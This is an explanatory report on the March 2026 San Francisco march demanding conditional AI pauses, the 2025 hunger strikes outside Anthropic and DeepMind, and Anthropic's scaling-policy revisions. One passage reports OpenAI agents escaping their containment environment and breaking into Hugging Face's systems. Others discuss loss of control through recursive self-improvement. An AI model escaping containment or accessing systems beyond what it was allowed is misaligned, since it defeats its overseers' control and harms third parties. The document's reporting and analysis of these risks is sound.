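# The Stop the AI Race march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, March 2026

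## What the march was about

On Saturday, March 21, 2026, about 200 people marched through San Francisco from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's. All three companies build advanced artificial intelligence. The organizer, a group named Stop the AI Race, made one demand in its online invitation (Stop The AI Race, 2026). It wanted the chief executive of each company to publicly commit to pausing the development of frontier AI if every other lab does the same. In this field, a lab is a company that develops frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

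### The three companies

The march began at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is run by Dario Amodei. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and its leaders warn about the dangers of AI more than most of their competitors do. By June 2026 the company was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

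Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, later fell out with it, and founded xAI in 2023. xAI's main product is the chatbot Grok, which some countries have blocked for producing sexualized deepfake images of women, as Fortune (2026) reported. In February, the month before the march, Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of the combined business at $1.25 trillion.

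xAI became SpaceXAI on July 6. On October 4, days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk said that the unit would be renamed SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). By late October SpaceX was using the new name for a network of business partners (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). SpaceX also held its initial public offering on June 12 (KSL, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*), so outside shareholders now own part of xAI's parent company.

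In August Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding startup that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. By November SpaceX was renting data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). One of the three companies on the march's route therefore now rents capacity to another, and SpaceX earns money from the growth of labs it competes with.

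Google DeepMind, the other leading American lab, was not on the route. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already said in January that he would be open to a pause of this kind.

### How a frontier model is made, and why some people fear it

A frontier model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. To train one, engineers feed it examples (mostly text, at first), measure how far its output is from the right answer, and use software to adjust the values slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialized chips repeat this step for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes the model's behavior as a list of rules, so even the people who trained it cannot look up what it will do in a new situation. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

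Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, broadly divides the work people do around the training run into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what to make of the results). AI models now do a good deal of both. If they came to do all of it, an AI system could design and build its own more capable successor, and that successor could build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

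Michaël Trazzi, an organizer of the march, told reporters that day that AI capable of automating AI research and improving itself "could be a danger to the human race, especially human extinction", as quoted by Futurism. He added that the heads of the labs themselves call the risk real.

Self-improvement could lead to a loss of control if faults in the models go uncorrected. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. While people do most of the work of building the next model, they have a chance to notice and correct such faults. As the models take over that work, its pace comes to depend on how many chips a lab has, and human checking falls behind; at Anthropic, human review of code had already become a bottleneck by June. A fault in one model could then pass to its successor and grow with each generation, while the staff understood less and less of what they were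 checking. Favaro and Clark regard this as one possibility among several. They also think that well-aligned models might solve the alignment problem themselves or be wise enough to stop, and that progress might stall before any of this happens.

Their article, published eleven weeks after the march, gives evidence of how near this is, most of it from the months before and after the march. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, making a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

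Models were weaker that spring at judging what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, showed Mythos Preview only the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the suggestion to the researcher's own choice 64 percent of the time. On its own, that figure greatly overstates the model's judgment, because Anthropic had picked those moments for the researcher's mistakes. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Still, the score comparable to the 64 percent was 51 percent for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, so the gap between models and researchers was narrowing.

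People inside the labs take the prospect seriously. OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025, three months before the march, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Clark said in May that he saw a better than 60 percent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Others are doubtful, as the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* indicates.

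The worry about control has other grounds besides self-improvement. In August OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

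### Why no lab stops alone

When asked why they carry on if they believe even part of this, people at the labs mostly point to the other labs. Anthropic holds that slowing down would probably be good if it gave the world more time, but could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view across the American industry by July, with labs saying that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single lab can risk going first.

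The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a standard problem in game theory. In a version with two labs, a lab that continues takes the lead if the other stops, and a lab that stops falls behind if the other continues. Continuing looks better either way, so both labs continue, even if both would prefer that neither did.

The same pattern applies to countries. Fortune (2026) described a long-held belief that a pause would give China the advantage. Some experts respond by proposing something like nuclear arms control, with checks and limits on both sides.

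Musk gave the Cursor staff a stranger reason, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control and SpaceX must therefore build it before others do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if the loss of control is certain, it hardly matters who builds it first. That seems right unless the first builder can shape the system in some lasting way before losing control of it, and Landymore found no such argument in the reported remarks.

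The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky gave a blunter reply to all of these reasons. When AI company staff asked Washington in July for a way to slow the technology down, he wrote of the company heads among the signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed this charge of bad faith among the main objections to their letter. Sinofsky has a point. The dilemma explains why a lab expects to lose by stopping, but the lab could still stop. Every lab can also argue that its rivals are less cautious, and they cannot all be right. But someone who accepts Sinofsky's point still has to say what one lab's halt would achieve if four or five competitors kept going.

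### The open letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had also asked the labs for a pause, one day short of three years before the march. Its signatories called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

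The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures. The Decoder named Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories.

Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed measuring power by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because most researchers thought it a good proxy. A pause could then apply to every training run above some threshold without affecting products already on sale or most other AI research.

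The institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but its staff conceded that the rules and institutions they hoped for would take longer than that to build. They also pointed to a precedent. Biologists had called a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA before a conference at Asilomar, California, set rules for the work in 1975. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because the biologists did not have investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

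No lab paused. Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, founded xAI the same year, and three years later he was one of the three executives the marchers wanted an answer from.

The institute's staff believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to go on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Stop the AI Race based its demand on much the same idea. But while the letter's signatories wanted an immediate halt, which each lab could decline by carrying on, the marchers wanted each lab to state what it would do if the others halted, which a chief executive can do without stopping any work.

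### Three demands that are easy to confuse

People who say "pause AI" may want quite different things.

The marchers did not demand that any lab pause unilaterally, meaning halt regardless of what the others do. A company could begin such a pause immediately, without an agreement or inspectors. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that a unilateral pause would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would change which lab was in front without bringing about any wider deliberation.

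The marchers asked each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause, a halt to developing new frontier models that would begin only if the other major labs credibly halted too. This commitment (the pledge) answers the competitive argument, because no lab would have to stop while its rivals continued. But if one major lab refuses, or if nobody can tell whether the others have really stopped, the condition may never be met, and the pledge would then have no effect.

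A treaty or a ban would come from governments and would bind companies whatever their chief executives had promised. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This halt would last longer than the six months in the 2023 letter but cover less, since a lab could keep training better models that fell short of superintelligence. Legal limits are slow to establish, however. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that such checks are possible, but adds that the infrastructure and trust behind these arrangements took decades to build.

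These demands were not always kept distinct, even on the day of the march. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) opened with protesters calling on the companies to halt frontier development temporarily, which sounds like a unilateral pause, and mentioned the condition only in the next paragraph. One participant, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, wanted the chief executives to announce that they would gladly stop if governments could solve the coordination problem. This is also a conditional pause, but its condition depends more on states than on rival labs. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI", but he did not say who would enforce it.

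## The hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025

Hunger strikers first demanded the pledge that the marchers wanted in March 2026. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's office in London and asked Demis Hassabis to commit to a conditional pause. They were following Guido Reichstadter, who had begun a fast outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco a few days earlier. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI, not just promise to pause.

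### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

Reichstadter, then 45, used to run a jewelry business in Florida and had staged physically demanding protests before. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). He had worried about powerful AI since college, and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that worry concrete.

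In *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, Zhou (2025) wrote that the hunger striker moved to the city in 2022, but 2024, the year Morgan gives, fits the rest of his story better. He came after meeting Sam Kirchner through Pause AI, which wants to delay superintelligence until it can be built safely, and in 2024 the two men founded Stop AI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but Pause AI forbids its members to break the law. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of Pause AI's American branch said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

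In February 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. Reichstadter was later arrested at the same building for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from it (KQED, *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*). He left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, so he seems to have begun his hunger strike independently, though he continued to recommend the group's website.

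He ate chicken and pasta on the evening of August 31. After that he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, as The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported. On September 1 he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard on Howard Street and gave the security guard in Anthropic's lobby a letter for Dario Amodei, asking for a meeting about the dangers of AI. He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

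By the second week Reichstadter was sitting hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat, drinking water that a construction worker from the building had given him, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. He told Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that he was "holding up okay". By then his body had begun to burn fat for lack of food. On day 16 he was still well enough to give an interview of about an hour.

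He stopped after 30 days, according to both Morgan and Futurism, which puts the end at September 30 or October 1. The exact date is uncertain because his chalkboard read "Day 1" on September 1, while some reporters counted only completed days. He had told Wilkins that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", and after a month Anthropic had given him neither. In his closing statement he blamed the companies and also governments, which he called "corrupt and inept" and accused of protecting the industry.

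### Trazzi and Sheremet outside DeepMind

Trazzi, 29, came from Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and had studied computer science and AI because he wanted to work on AI safety. He worked on it at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that has since closed, and later moved into media with a YouTube channel, a podcast and a documentary about American AI policy. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025), he explained that he did not think the models of the time could directly cause a catastrophe. He feared self-improving AI, which he would warn of again at the march, and thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2030.

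He began on September 5. That afternoon he defended Reichstadter's choice of target in an online comment. Remmelt (2025) reposted his opening statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* before two in the morning, Greenwich time. Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him at about the same time and said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. Reichstadter said nobody had coordinated the two protests beforehand.

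Trazzi's own announcement shows that he fasted for about six days, although reports range from one week to several. On Thursday, September 11, he posted that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues," he wrote. Not long before, he had told a critic that he was watching his health, that medics near King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency, and that strikes of this length seemed relatively safe to him.

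Sheremet carried on without him. That Saturday, The San Francisco Standard heard a video call in which Reichstadter, by then two weeks into his hunger strike, coached Sheremet on what to take. Reichstadter told him the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten good inhabitants, and wondered aloud whether Anthropic had "10 people of integrity".

According to later accounts, the London strike lasted 18 days. Only Sheremet could have fasted that long, and he would have finished around September 22 or 23, within the three-week limit he had set himself. Accounts that Trazzi fasted for several weeks are probably based on the length of the whole protest.

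Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter, said she might begin her own hunger strike. Another protester livestreamed a fast on water and electrolytes, planning to continue for at least 18 days. This person wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research and, according to *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, would have fasted outside a lab if not for visa and money problems.

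### Stopping, or promising to stop

The public statements from the two cities share much of their wording. Both call the situation an emergency and ask the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too.

Reichstadter's own statement demanded a unilateral pause, with diplomacy to follow. As reproduced in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, it called on Anthropic's people "to immediately stop their reckless actions", without requiring other companies to stop too. The demand also reflects his view of the technology. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, he said Stop AI was founded on the belief that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to be built. Someone who believes that has little reason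 to make one company's pause depend on another's.

Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. "This isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress," he wrote in his essay. He expected one such statement to make the next one easier. In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), he argued that if enough of the leaders said it publicly, "then you get global coordination around a pause."

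The labs usually say that if they stopped, their rivals would carry on. That answers Reichstadter's demand but not Trazzi's, because a chief executive who refuses Trazzi is in effect saying that his company would go on even if everyone else stopped. Trazzi thought DeepMind could plausibly agree, given what Hassabis had already said about the risks. In 2023 Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman had all signed a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The one advantage of Reichstadter's demand was that work would have stopped on the day Anthropic granted it.

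Trazzi was also inconsistent about what he wanted labs to stop. In his online posts he asked them to stop *developing* frontier models, but when he described the demand to Business Insider, he spoke both times of not *releasing* them. A lab that stopped releasing models could still train them and use them in its own research, and Trazzi said he feared AI that builds its successors inside a lab. The invitation to the March protest called for stopping development and did not mention releases.

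### How a hunger strike puts pressure on a company

A hunger strike is usually said to work because the people in charge have a conscience, or at least a reputation to protect. They do not want to watch somebody die, look responsible for the death, or give the other side a martyr. One reader of *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* set out this explanation, then asked why anyone in power should change course if the striker announces at the start that he will not fast to the death.

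In London, Sheremet had named an end date and Trazzi had medics nearby. These were sensible precautions, but they left DeepMind free to wait. Before Trazzi started, an acquaintance had told him that DeepMind should ignore him if he was not willing to die, and that if he was, he would be throwing away a life that could do more for the cause. Reichstadter's open-ended fast was a stronger threat, but it had less leverage than a prisoner's hunger strike because jailers are responsible for the lives of the people they hold, whereas Reichstadter was on a public sidewalk and could go home.

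So the strikers relied mostly on other kinds of pressure. A hunger strike is what economists call a costly signal. Anyone can say that AI might kill everybody, but few people will go hungry for a month to show they believe it, and onlookers may wonder why someone would. Reichstadter's model was the civil rights movement. He cited the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, where by his figures the police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren and the country's view of segregation changed. The example supports his faith in sacrifice better than his method, because thousands of people took to the streets in Birmingham and his own protest was far smaller.

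In a September 5 comment on a post of Reichstadter's statement, Trazzi conceded that protesting at the most reckless lab would seem to make more sense, but he still thought Anthropic was a good choice. Many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. He believed that such employees and Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had been the two main pressures on the company over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Trazzi also argued that Amodei had said more about the dangers than other lab heads and would look inconsistent if he dismissed the protest. A meeting with Anthropic's leaders seemed likelier than one with OpenAI's, and Reichstadter would probably not have lasted long outside OpenAI after his earlier protest there with chains.

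### What came back

Reichstadter wanted a meeting with Amodei, but neither company responded publicly. Neither immediately replied when Business Insider asked for comment, and Morgan reported in February 2026 that Anthropic and DeepMind had not responded.

Employees were friendlier. Trazzi wrote that people who worked at Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support. Another commenter, describing his posts, said he had talked with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, a leading researcher there, who was mildly sympathetic. These reports all come from Trazzi, and brief expressions of support don't show that anyone was willing to act. Mikhail Samin, the critic whom Trazzi had reassured about his health, pointed out that some people at DeepMind were already deeply pessimistic about AI and worked there anyway. He doubted that the strike would change what any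 of them did.

The strikers got a lot of press attention for three men, one of whom stopped after six days. Wilkins covered the protest within days in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, and at one point Trazzi counted two articles in Business Insider and three interviews in 24 hours. In January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary about the protest. His post announcing it, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), listed coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. Some of the coverage was unflattering, including a Telegraph headline that called them "Anti-AI Doom Prophets".

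### The critics

The harshest criticism came from people who share the strikers' fears, including Samin. He wrote that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not begun. He argued that a hunger strike needs a target who will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and that no AI company would change its plans because a few outsiders had stopped eating. He added that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely, and that seeing someone fast teaches people nothing about why AI might kill everyone if they do not already believe it could. He called the strikes "vibe-protesting", meaning that people who felt powerless had done what felt right without working out how it would help.

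Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said that he had never painted Hassabis as a villain, that his request was reasonable, and that he did not feel powerless. He also credited Reichstadter, writing that without the strike in San Francisco he would not have been sitting outside DeepMind. Reichstadter's tone was different. He was telling reporters that the companies were "trying to kill you and your family", and he wanted to "lock their f**cking doors shut".

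Samin had a better objection to the London demand. The other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the US government made them, so a promise that depended on their agreement would never take effect. He thought Trazzi should ask DeepMind to ask the government to stop everyone. Another participant replied that this made the demand clever, because DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, and its agreement would be a publicity victory for people who want a pause. Both seem to be right. They expected the promise to produce a public statement of position but no halt, and differed only over whether that was worth a hunger strike.

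Others worried about the strikers themselves. The statement also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* wrote that the strike looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter reported the post to the moderators, thinking that the strike could not coerce Anthropic, would reach mostly people who already agreed, and might tempt others to copy it. Reichstadter's fast did lead others to strike, and one of them fainted within a week.

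A second commenter there had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work. The commenter thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss protest, but was very unsure whether the evidence extends to hunger strikes. That caution seems right, because studies of large protests provide little evidence about one man's hunger strike.

Writing from outside the field, Murrell (2025) argued in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* that experts doubt AI will wipe out humanity, and that perhaps the protests should be inspired by its present harms instead, such as biased systems, lost jobs, mass surveillance and deepfakes. The claim about experts is too simple, because Nobel laureates and the heads of the labs have signed warnings about extinction. The complaint about present harms applies more to the London strike, where Trazzi and Sheremet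 spoke only about extinction, than to the one in San Francisco. There, Reichstadter said in his statement that AI was already doing serious harm to society, and Thomas Sorgen, beside him, talked about jobs, privacy and the energy that data centers use.

### From the strikes to the march

Trazzi had offered to revisit the argument with Samin at the end of the year, and he presented the documentary as his answer. A stronger one came within two weeks of its release, when Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to a pause if everyone else paused too. Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed". The invitation to the March protest recalled the strikers' September request to Hassabis, reported his answer, and added, "Public pressure works." No one can know whether pressure led to that answer. It came four months after the request, DeepMind had never acknowledged the strike, and Hassabis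 had been voicing concern about AI for years before it.

In March 2026, Futurism judged the fast outside Anthropic a failure because development of Claude had not paused. That is fair by Reichstadter's own standard. He still joined the march, where the crowd asked Amodei for less than Reichstadter had asked for.

The organizers took their demand from the London hunger strike and expanded it. The September statement had covered "all the other major AI companies". Stop The AI Race extended this to every other lab in the world, in China as well as the United States, and wanted independent auditors to check that they had stopped. In his comment of September 5, Trazzi had predicted that the protest would start at Anthropic and move on to the other labs. The march set off from the same Howard Street building where Reichstadter had held his San Francisco hunger strike. It did not involve fasting,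 and the program ended with food in Dolores Park.

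## What the companies had promised before the march

The organizers based their case on the companies' own earlier statements. In its invitation, Stop The AI Race said that Demis Hassabis was open to a conditional pause, and that Dario Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. It also pointed out that OpenAI's charter committed the company to stop competing in some circumstances. It accused Anthropic of having "quietly dropped" a pause commitment in February, and OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments as it became a for-profit corporation. Most of this is accurate, but nearly every company statement came with a condition that the organizers shortened or left out.

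### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In version 1.0, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required better security against theft and stricter checks before release.

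Anthropic wrote in bold on the second page that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling", or to delay releases, whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to meet the safety rules for them.

The policy also described how a pause would start. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted to count better methods as extra compute) grew fourfold. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training run. It set the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards for the next level were ready, staff would stop training and check whether it was a false alarm. If it was, they would write better tests and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until Anthropic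 had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Anthropic's commitment to pause depended little on what its rivals did. The company said it would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it said that even if other companies' models were just as dangerous, that would not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. When the British government asked AI companies about their safety policies, Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy unilaterally, and that the commitment to pause was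 perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, gave the company a much broader exception to its own requirements. The May 2025 text again puts the exception in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its requirements, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act.

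The main text still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model became as capable as one it could not yet secure. But the chief executive could approve faster or simpler measures in place of the missing safeguards if they gave the same assurance, and Anthropic expected rarely to need anything stronger. For the last 16 months before the 2026 rewrite, the promise to pause already depended partly on what rivals did, though this appeared only in the footnotes.

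### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, less than four weeks before the march. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what the company thought the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic wrote that it would try to promote the industry-wide measures but that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

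Anthropic kept the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025. It also promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it described as public targets rather than hard commitments. For more capable models, the old policy had required security good enough to stop hackers working for a foreign government. The new policy made this a recommendation to the industry.

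It also removed an early trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the old policy, new requirements applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The only remaining threshold for automated AI research is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had estimated that pace at a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so two years of progress in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35).

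In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic will still delay development. In the first, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that meets the new research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at or near that threshold can make such an argument, and Anthropic's safety measures are weaker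 than theirs. The appendix is still in version 3.4, from July 2026.

The lead clause would commit Anthropic to a kind of conditional pause if every other lab verifiably halted, as the marchers wanted. If Anthropic then came close to the threshold, it would have clear evidence that no other lab was about to reach it, and its policy would require it to wait until it could argue that its model was safe. But Anthropic could keep developing weaker models in the meantime, and it would decide for itself when its argument was strong enough.

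### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed the danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

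The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

All three relied on the familiar argument that a lab that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks that Futurism quoted, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

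Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote about it the same day, speaking for himself and not the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. Anyone at Anthropic who declared that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have greatly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

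This is a better argument than the one about rivals, because it would apply even to a company with no fear of falling behind. But if a promise is so hard to keep that the people who made it are tempted to misread their own tests, the argument supports handing the tests to someone else just as well. Anthropic has moved slightly in that direction. It now requires outside review of a risk assessment, but only when the assessment covers a model past the new research threshold and its public version omits important information.

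### Dropped or replaced

Others besides the marchers concluded that Anthropic had dropped a commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund also used the word "dropped", although they came to think fairly well of the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep.

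Karnofsky disputed how much of a commitment Anthropic had dropped. He wrote that the company could always revise the policy, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal when he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He called what was dropped "implied unilateral commitments". But he admitted that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

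Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic's employees had done more than leave an impression. They had told him more than a dozen times, he wrote, that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He quoted an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence from the second page, and called the complaint lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

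Habryka called the change a meaningful breaking of a promise, but he also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules, but argued that people had relied on those rules and that labs and governments would now find it harder to trust each other's promises. That last point matters for the march because the pledge would also be a promise about what a company will do later, when it is under pressure and the promise has become harder to keep.

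"Dropped" is the right word for the general commitment. From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, and the two cases in the appendix replace only a small part of that promise. "Quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new text with an announcement, Kaplan discussed it with TIME, and Karnofsky defended it at length and answered objections. Still, the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement, so someone who read only that could have missed the biggest change.

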